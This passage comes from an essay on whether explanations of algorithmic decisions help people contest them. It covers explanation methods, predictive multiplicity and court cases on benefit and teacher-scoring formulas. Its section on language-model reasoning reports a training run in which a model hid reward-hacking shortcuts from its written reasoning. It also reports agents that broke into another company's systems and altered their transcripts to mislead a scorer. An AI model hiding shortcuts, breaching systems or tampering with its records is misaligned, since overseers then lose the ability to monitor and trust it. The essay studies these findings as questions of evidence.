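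The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing causes, both the result of an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't settle that order, since an attentive operator and the Volvo's brakes would each probably have done so. The board presumably put Vasquez first because watching the road was her job.

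The legal consequences were more lopsided than the findings. Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor's letter gave no further reasons. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who warned against treating the letter as exonerating Uber.

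Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyer said at the hearing that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, it was only a matter of time before this happened, and that the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". They were arguing about duty and control, which the reconstruction of the software could not settle.

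Herzberg's family also could not have used the board's report if they had sued for damages. Federal law forbids using any part of such a report in a civil suit over the accident, because the board investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign fault.

### Putting the organization back in

Supporters of explanations can reasonably reply that explanations can cover the organization as well as the model's inputs. The calculation above included the threshold and the check without a change of method, and the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash included the staffing.

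In the benefits agency's case, anyone with the claimant's score can easily see that the old threshold would not have stopped her claim. But an investigator needs the agency's records to know that there was an old threshold, and the managers' emails or testimony to know why it changed. The investigator could use past files, if the agency kept them, to estimate what the caseworkers would have caught, or ask experienced caseworkers to review a sample of the stopped claims.

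This sort of work took the board 20 months in Tempe, and few people who lose a benefit payment can expect a similar inquiry. Investigators used the car's data and interior video, the operator's streaming records, staff interviews, and simulations by both Volvo and Uber. A police officer also stood at the roadside at night with a bicycle so that investigators could find out how far away a driver would have seen her.

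More evidence wouldn't remove every difficulty. In the example, the threshold counts as a cause because it used to be 0.60. If the agency had started at 0.50 with no caseworkers, there would be no earlier arrangement to compare with, and someone would have to argue about what a responsible agency would have done. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal, since normality is known to affect what people call a cause. But a normal practice can still be careless. If every benefits agency stopped payments without checking, the missing check might no longer seem like a cause.

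Someone also has to decide where the list ends. The NTSB went as far as the state government. A benefits agency might want to include the ministry that set its savings target, and the ministry might object.

A wider explanation is more practical than it sounds because most of the work needs doing only once. Each claimant has her own income and address, but the threshold and the missing check were the same for all 80 people in every thousand who lost their payments. The agency could investigate its own choices once and use the result in every letter. It could write to the 72 people who scored 0.55: "In March we lowered our threshold. Under the old one, you would have kept your payments." It could tell the other 8, who were also over the old threshold, that a caseworker would once have read their files before anyone stopped their money. These explanations would be short and accurate, but the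 agency has strong reasons not to send them.

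## Whether an explanation supplied by the deployer can serve as evidence

Suppose the benefits claimant sues, and the agency gives the court a report explaining her score of 0.55. The agency's own staff chose the explanation method, ran it and wrote the report, and the agency will have to pay if she wins. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations given in these circumstances are of very limited use. Their paper covers post-hoc explanations of complicated models, but part of their argument applies even to the agency's short formula.

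### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues think explanations can be useful in what they call a cooperative context. For example, a company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand what it does, and everyone involved has a reason to replace an explanation method that misleads the doctors. A bank that refuses someone a loan is in an adversarial context. It expects that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to give one that leaves nothing to challenge. People who deal with each other for years lose each other's trust if they give false explanations, but a rejected applicant may never deal with the bank again.

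Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's output has no unique true reason. If it had one, opposed interests would matter less, just as two accountants working for opposing sides should get the same total from the same invoices. Whoever explains the output has to choose a method, the method's settings and often a group of people to compare the affected person with. The organization giving the explanation usually chose the model too. Each choice can be reasonable and still change the explanation, so the organization can get one that suits it without saying anything false. Organizations can also make explanations deliberately misleading, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

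Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets to test how much these choices matter. In one test, a model used 12 facts from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers applied four explanation methods to one of its predictions. A version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to capital gains.

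Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German dataset of loan applicants, so a lender could choose whichever it liked. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision about that person.

Another test used two models that predict whether a patient's diabetes will get worse. The models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two predictions.

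A sensible-looking explanation gives a court poor evidence that a model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a model that diagnosed breast tumors with 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned diagnoses, and its accuracy was only 36 percent. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

These examples don't show how often explanations conflict in practice. In many of the cases Bordt and colleagues plotted, the methods partly agreed.

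### A second baseline for the claimant

The agency's formula is simple enough to show how this can happen without any trick. Earlier, the baseline was the average of all the agency's claimants. But this claimant has a job, so the agency could reasonably compare her with claimants who have jobs. Suppose that 80 percent of them have irregular income reports, 10 percent have recently moved and 20 percent sent their form in late. Their average score is

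$$0.10+0.8(0.30)+0.1(0.15)+0.2(0.10)=0.375$$

Each attribution is the rule's amount for a feature, multiplied by the difference between the claimant's value and the group's average.

| Input | Compared with all claimants | Compared with claimants who have jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.30 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.18 | 0.30 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.06 |
| Recent move | 0.15 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.12 | 0.15 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.135 |
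| Form on time | 0.10 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01 | 0.10 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02 |
| Difference from the group's average | +0.29 | +0.175 |

The "main reason" for her score has changed from her income to her move, although the rule, her file and the decision are the same. Both columns are correct. Irregular income explains much of why she scored higher than claimants in general, but little of why she scored higher than other people with jobs, since most of them have it too.

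The agency would prefer to show a court the first column, which emphasizes her income reports, and her lawyer would prefer the second, which emphasizes the agency's rule. The faithfulness test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose can't be used to choose between them, because both columns follow correctly from the formula.

A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the claimant would have lost her payments anyway, instead of asking what the main reason was. Without either the move or the irregular income, she would have kept her payments, whichever group the agency compares her with. That question has a fixed answer here, unlike the question of the main reason, and it is closer to the test for causation in negligence law.

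### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

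Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular explanation methods. One of their tests used a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, including each one's COMPAS risk category. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed less on news articles, where the inputs are words. In most comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words held the same position in both rankings. The methods agreed more on some images, where two of them produced almost the same ranking of regions.

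Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as the two columns for the claimant do. But practitioners lacked a good way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. An expert witness who testified that she used SHAP because she always does would be following common practice, but would give the court little reason to believe her.

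Agreement between explanation methods isn't a reliable sign that their explanations are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control while training a model. This may be convenient for users of the explanations, but two methods can then agree because someone trained the model to make them agree.

### Equally accurate models

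More recent work focuses on the choice of the model itself. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the agency had also considered a rule that adds 0.05 for a recent move and 0.20 for a late form, and is otherwise the same as its own. The claimant would have scored 0.45 and kept her payments. The two rules reach different decisions about only two groups:

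- The agency's rule stops payments to people with irregular income who have moved but sent their form in on time. With the proportions of all claimants given earlier, this is 72 people in every 1,000.
- The other rule stops payments to people with irregular income who sent their form in late but haven't moved, who make up 32 in every 1,000.

If half the people in each group are committing fraud, each rule gets 52 of these 104 people wrong, so the two rules are equally accurate. But the agency's rule stops payments to 36 innocent people and misses 16 cheats, while the other rule stops payments to 16 innocent people and misses 36 cheats. If somebody at the agency compared the rules and chose the first, that person decided to accept more wrongly stopped payments to catch more fraud. An explanation of the claimant's 0.55 would be accurate but would not show this decision.

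*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that if one model denies a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision's objectivity. It also cites earlier findings that models disagree most about people close to the cutoff, and that this disagreement disproportionately affects members of minority groups. The claimant's score of 0.55 is close to the threshold of 0.50, so the choice of model could change the outcome.

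Equally accurate models seem to disagree about individuals more often in some settings than in others. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds medical models that perform equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same patient. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) finds that similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending can agree about individuals much more often than the theoretical worst case suggests. An organization could use such a result in its defense. If nearly every good model would have stopped the claimant's payments, she could hardly blame the agency's choice of model, though the data behind all of those models might be faulty.

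Several of these papers propose ways to handle people on whom models disagree. The medical paper recommends combining several models and making no prediction when they conflict, which also improved accuracy. Singh and Castillo had good results from giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigned. If the agency did this with its two rules, it would stop payments only to the 8 people in every 1,000 whom both rules flag.

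*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much comparable models' predictions differ for each person, and argues that deployers should have access to this information under the EU's AI Act. This information would also be useful evidence of fault. If an agency knew that the models gave conflicting predictions for the claimant and stopped her payments without checking her file, it could not claim that it had no reason to doubt the result.

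### Reasons written by a language model

If the agency used a language model, it might not need a separate explanation method. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the agency could print that. Such reasoning looks like a record made at the time of the decision, which courts would ordinarily find more convincing than an account prepared for a lawsuit. But the model may have relied on something it didn't write down. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that it is unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they provide.

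Some of the best recent evidence comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It describes a small training run that was not part of any product. Models are trained with rewards for good results, and they sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well.

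Over the course of training that penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model mention its shortcuts less often without making it take fewer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

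This was one small run that didn't involve benefits decisions, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. But the same thing could plausibly happen at a company that sells models to benefits agencies. The company might notice its model writing that people who move house are probably cheating and, with good intentions, train it to stop. The model might then stop writing this but still treat moving as suspicious, and the claimant would get a letter that mentioned only her income. To decide how much weight to give the letter as evidence, a court would need to know how the company trained the model to write its reasons.

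Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade, and that the limits of many new techniques are poorly understood.

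After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had a chance to assess how reliable such records are. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into how to alter or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed more skillful ones.

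METR also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said the model was not available to its own researchers either. To rerun a decision, an organization has to keep the model as well as the inputs. If the agency rents its model from another company, that company may have replaced the model by the time the claimant's case reaches a judge.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine what the model computed instead of what it wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, into ordinary sentences. One language model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train both together, favoring descriptions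 that contain enough information to rebuild the activations.

The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model classified the situation as a test without writing this down. A similar omission would matter in the claimant's case if a model had treated her move as suspicious but written only about her income. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, only ones that are useful to the second model. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and a court would need someone to do the same.

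According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to account for everything a model does, which has proved difficult, toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic has built monitors for its models on tools that do this. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehave. But it doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense against misbehavior, and it would be odd for a court to rely on them more heavily than their developers do.

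Different tools also give different results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compare three versions of a technique for reading the concepts a model is using partway through its work, and find that the newest reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the other two. An expert who had testified using an older version might have missed some of those steps.

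The claimant may also have trouble finding someone to run such a test. It requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents its model wouldn't have. The company that built the model would have that access, but she might be suing that company too, and it would have its own reasons to blame the agency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tool for several models that anyone can download, so outside experts could at least examine those.

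### What a court could do about it

Bordt and colleagues expect large parts of their criticism not to apply to readable models, although they knew of no research testing such models between parties with opposing interests. Organizations may not have to give up accuracy to use a readable model. Singh and Castillo's readable models for predicting reoffending improved predictive performance and reduced differences in error rates between groups.

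The claimant's two columns show that even a readable formula can be summarized in conflicting ways. Disclosing the formula along with any summary solves this, because the claimant's expert can then work out the rest. A formula may therefore be good evidence even though the Court of Justice held in CK's case that a complex one is not an adequate explanation for an ordinary person.

When nobody can interpret a model, Bordt and colleagues recommend letting an independent examiner run it on any cases she chooses. She could change only the claimant's address and see whether the output changes, or run thousands of files to find out whether the model flags some groups more often than others. They argue that this access makes the organization's explanations unnecessary, since she would have to run the model to check them anyway.

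This goes a little too far. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible cases, and an explanation may help the examiner choose where to start. It also commits the organization to an account that she can test. If the agency swore that the move made no difference and the examiner found that it did, the false statement would itself be useful evidence. Bordt and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how much an examiner can learn from running a model, and that a thorough examination could take a lot of people and money. Even a thorough examination of the model would not show her why the agency's managers lowered the threshold.

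A regulator could also fix the method in advance, for example by requiring every benefits agency to use the same explanation method and to compare each claimant with all claimants from the previous year. An agency could then no longer try several baselines and report the one it liked best. The prescribed baseline would still be somewhat arbitrary, and the agency would still choose the model, which also affects the explanation. But consistency would have some value, because people could compare the explanations they received.

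Finally, courts have long experience with evidence from people who want to win. Each side in a lawsuit may pay an expert, and judges still hear that expert but let the other side question them. The claimant's lawyer could ask the agency's expert which other baselines she tried and what they showed, and the claimant's expert could present the second column. If the agency's explanation hurts its own case, it deserves more trust than one that helps, because the agency had no motive to invent it. Bordt and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when nobody can question the explanation.

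A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, as the court in Vienna did for CK, but CK had been in litigation for years by then. A claimant who has lost a month's benefits may have no lawyer, let alone an expert, and the explanation in the agency's letter may be the only one she sees.

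## Whether explanations help people overturn decisions

Even with an accurate letter explaining her score, the benefits claimant still has to know that a model was involved, find a mistake or an unlawful ground in the decision, reach someone with the power to change it, and then get her money. Explaining her score of 0.55 is most likely to help her find a mistake, but court records and appeal figures suggest that people often get stuck at one of the other steps.

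### Learning that a model was involved

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries and found that not knowing the reasons for the decision was the main obstacle in only 7 percent of them. But people who never learn that a model scored them have no reason to ask about it or sue, so court records are bound to understate how often a lack of information prevents a challenge.

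A duty to notify people helps because they don't have to suspect anything first. US lenders must tell applicants when they refuse them credit, and must either list the main reasons or say that applicants can ask for them. Lenders don't have to mention that they used a model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that lenders can't escape this duty by using a model too complex to explain. The duty comes from a statute, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance.

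It is hard to know how much these notices help, since lenders don't have to report how many applicants use them to get a refusal reversed. Stewart points out that an applicant refused for a "high debt-to-income ratio" can't confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result. The applicant does at least know that she was refused, and roughly why.

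In Europe, people who want to know more about an automated decision usually have to ask, and they may learn little. Jacob Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited customers to ask 26 insurers in five European countries how they set premiums, and found shortcomings and omissions in the responses. CK spent years in court over the explanation of her credit assessment.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers information about automated decisions that affected their work. These included Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, in which the court thought human involvement was little more than symbolic. That October, another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers could use the information to challenge the accusations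 of fraud, but winning a right to information doesn't by itself reopen an account.

### Finding a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods are of limited use for contesting a decision. They distinguish contesting from "recourse", in which a person accepts that the decision was right and changes something about herself to get a better one.

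Suppose the claimant learns that a person identical to her, except for the recent move, would have kept her payments. She may reasonably think the agency should treat two such similar people alike. If she is right, the agency has made a mistake about one of them, but it could be about the other person, who perhaps should have lost her payments too. The explanation therefore doesn't show that the decision about the claimant is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this result and reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods.

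Their argument concerns decisions that are mistaken by the organization's own standards. A counterfactual can be much stronger evidence when someone challenges a decision as unlawful. If changing only the claimant's race would have changed the decision, she can start to build a discrimination case, whether or not the agency was right to suspect her of fraud.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence for showing that a decision is mistaken. One is disagreement among models that are equally well supported. Suppose the agency could have built 100 such models, and 30 of them would have let the claimant keep her payments. Whichever answer is right for her, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. So if the agency picked among them more or less at random, and her file is accurate, there is at least a 30 percent chance that its model is wrong about her.

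A claimant can also contest a decision with evidence that the model never considered, such as the shift work that explains why her income varies. She can often produce this evidence without knowing anything about the model.

A decision can also be wrong because of an error in the person's file. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 Americans checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About a quarter found an error that could have affected their credit score. After the errors were disputed, about 13 percent of all participants saw their score change, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans. They needed to see their data and get help reading it, but they didn't need an explanation of how the scoring model worked.

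The Idaho lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows how much more people can find when they see what a formula is based on. The state sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who gets home care through Medicaid, a public health insurance program. According to the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint*, the state cut some budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation and treated its method as secret.

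The software's arithmetic was much like the benefits agency's rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the software calculated the budget of one woman, K.C. It started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs. The state attached a copy of this calculation to its budget notices. A federal appeals court nevertheless held that one version of the notice was inadequate because it did not show why budgets had gone down. A list of this year's additions and subtractions doesn't show someone whose budget has fallen what changed since last year.

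The plaintiffs also obtained the documents behind the calculation and questioned state employees under oath. They learned that:

- The state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 of them to build the tool. One faulty record showed a budget of $24 million.
- Employees estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 percent of people too little. Nobody had checked how many people this had actually happened to.
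- Staff used to reconsider budgets, and they raised 62 percent of those they looked at. The state had abolished this review.

K.C. could not have discovered any of this by studying her own additions and subtractions. In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily, which violated their constitutional right to due process.

The Houston school district gave teachers an overview of how a company's formula measured student progress, guidance on reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), this was not enough for a teacher to check her score. She would have needed the company's software and the data behind every other teacher's score, because one error could affect every score. The teachers' expert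 had far more access than a teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores, and the district couldn't check them either.

The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had described its methods to the controllers, and they could question its director, but their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have had the chance to run their own tests. Smith thought the teachers needed a similar chance to test their scores, and he let them proceed with their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure.

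He rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the teachers couldn't object to the district's choice of a crude measure. They could still object to being unable to check their scores.

In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred Arkansas from using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the new rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The algorithm had replaced nurses' judgments. The people who sued alleged that this cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of a 2017 ruling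 that upheld a temporary order against the system. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had also mishandled cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, but the ground on which the plaintiffs won had nothing to do with the algorithm's accuracy.

### Explanation compared with access

Stewart tried to measure whether explanations or access to evidence mattered more across his 168 cases. He counted plaintiffs as having access if they obtained at least some of the system's inputs or outputs, or could work out patterns from data about many people. Among the cases that had ended, plaintiffs with access succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11.

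The quality of the organization's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access, the success rate was 94 percent both for those who had received detailed explanations and for those who had received none. In four cases the plaintiffs had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four cases failed.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, and Stewart acknowledges that his data can't show that access causes success. One researcher classified every case, and very few of the cases without access had ended. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order more disclosure when a case already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that already have a better case, so it isn't surprising that those counted as having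 access won more often.

Still, the Idaho and Houston cases fit the pattern. Stewart proposes letting affected people run the model themselves on up to 50 altered versions of their own file. In his invented example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. An employer probably wouldn't choose to send her that counterfactual.

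This would have helped the applicant in the example, but it wouldn't have revealed Idaho's missing records or abolished review. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who contest decisions also need to know why an organization developed and deployed the system.

### Reaching someone who can change the decision

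People in Idaho who thought their budget was too low could appeal, but the appeal was hard to use. An official could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined. The state didn't explain denials at this stage. If people went on to a hearing, the officer could send the matter back but couldn't change the budget. The state also refused to let them use an assessment booklet as evidence because a publisher owned the copyright, even though a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

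They also had little help with appeals. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian, and the state didn't specifically pay anyone to work on appeals. One coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. The judge wrote that notice and an explanation "will mean little" to a disabled person who has to appeal alone. He ordered the state to plan how it would find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

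This problem seems to be widespread, judging by figures from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health insurance, mostly to people over 65. According to KFF, a health policy organization, patients and their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2024, and the insurers partly or fully reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed decisions.

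People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so we can't conclude that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals, roughly 880 went unchallenged and about 100 were reversed. If only one in nine of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, about as many wrong refusals were left in place as were reversed.

The figures include refusals that involved no model, and they don't show why people didn't appeal. But most of those who did appeal succeeded, presumably because of medical evidence rather than an explanation of a model's output. A letter telling these patients how often appeals succeed, with a form to sign, might help them more than a feature attribution.

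The official who hears an appeal also has to be willing to overrule the model. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. They overruled the AI more often after an explanation showed them that it marked down women and non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, though less so when the explanations were presented as purely financial. Caseworkers at a benefits agency might also avoid explanations if they were rewarded for saving money.

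When an official makes the final decision, it can also be unclear how much the model mattered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the affected person has to understand both the model's recommendation and how the official used it. Courts have disagreed about how much weight to give the official's role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let a judge consider a COMPAS risk score, even though its calculation was secret, because the score did not determine the sentence. Houston's school district argued similarly that a hearing officer was free to ignore a teacher's score. Judge Smith didn't believe this, because the district had a goal of removing at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

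An explanation of the score would not have helped tell these situations apart. The teachers needed the district's personnel policies to show that the scores actually determined who lost their jobs.

### Feeling fairly treated

Most experiments on contesting decisions measure whether people think a process is fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story in which a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to someone called Kim. They randomly assigned each person to one of 24 versions, which varied in four ways:

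- The bank either explained the refusal, giving the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals, or only listed the information it had used.
- The system was either fully automated, or an employee checked its decision when its confidence was low.
- Kim had no right to appeal, could object and supply new information, or could ask a different person to decide afresh.
- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

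Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as much fairer, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation in those ratings after setting aside variation due to the other factors. The right to appeal accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how fair participants thought the procedure was. Neither the employee's check nor the purpose of the loan had a detectable effect on ratings of the procedure. Both kinds of fairness contributed to participants' overall judgment, but fairness of the procedure contributed more.

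Participants gave the right to appeal no more weight when an explanation was also provided. This is a little surprising, since the usual argument for explanations is that people need them to appeal effectively. Participants may not have thought about what Kim would write in an appeal.

Participants also weren't very impressed by the appeals. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express her views at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when she could object, and −0.65 when she could get a new decision-maker. They rated her influence over the outcome below −1 in every version. Yurrita and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so these findings are less certain than the main results.

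Nobody in the study was denied a loan or filed an appeal, so the participants would have given the same ratings even if the bank had secretly planned to reject every appeal. The study therefore shows that explanations and appeals make a process seem fairer, but not whether either one helps people overturn decisions.

More recent studies have a similar limitation. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, compared people's preferences among hypothetical hiring processes. A right to appeal increased people's preference for a process by about 2.5 percentage points more when a human was involved than when AI decided alone. This difference lost statistical significance when the researchers used another common method of analysis. If it is real, job seekers may doubt that an appeal is worth much when no human is involved in the decision.

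*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied what people would need to challenge public-sector decisions. People wanted help from others in making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and a proper account of who was responsible. This is close to what the Idaho judge thought people needed.

An agency could fairly easily run a better experiment. When it stops people's payments, it could randomly send some of them a detailed explanation and others its ordinary letter, then compare how many in each group appeal and how many get their money back. It could also offer a third group free help with an appeal.

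### Getting a remedy

In October 2017 the Houston school district settled with its teachers, agreeing to stop using the secret formula and to pay $237,000 toward the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said that this effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standards. But the teachers had sued to prevent future dismissals, not for damages, and the court's ruling gave no compensation to the 12 union members identified by the union as having resigned, retired or changed jobs after the district moved to end their contracts over low scores.

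Disabled people in Arkansas won a ban on the algorithm, but the state got around it within days. The judge had objected only to the lack of public notice, so the state proposed an emergency rule, which legislators approved the same week. The judge then found the state in contempt of court for continuing to use the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state's supreme court overturned that finding in 2019, by five votes to two, because the emergency rule had complied with the judge's order.

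What people get when they win therefore depends partly on why they won. Arkansas could satisfy the court by adopting the same formula through the proper procedure. In Idaho, the plaintiffs had shown that the tool itself was unreliable, so the court told the state to improve it and test it regularly. The judge also awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in legal fees for the first four years of the case. The state objected to paying for the hours their lawyers had spent investigating the tool, but the judge made it pay because understanding the tool had been "crucial" to their arguments.

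The most immediate help in Idaho had come much earlier and required less knowledge of the tool. After finding the state's notices inadequate, the court restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels and stopped further cuts until the state could explain them properly. Replacing the tool has been much slower. The state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, it has yet to put a fair one in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

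## What evidence courts have used to look for fault

The disabled people in Idaho learned how the state had built its budget tool by suing, which let them demand documents and question employees under oath. This stage of a US lawsuit, called discovery, often leads to disputes about what a company must hand over. The judge decides whether the disputed material bears on the legal claim, so the rulings show what judges think they need to know about a model. But these rulings come early in a case, before anyone has proved anything.

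### A promise that physicians would decide

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group, an insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, in a federal court in Minnesota. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, whose estimates include how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the program in place of physicians to deny coverage.

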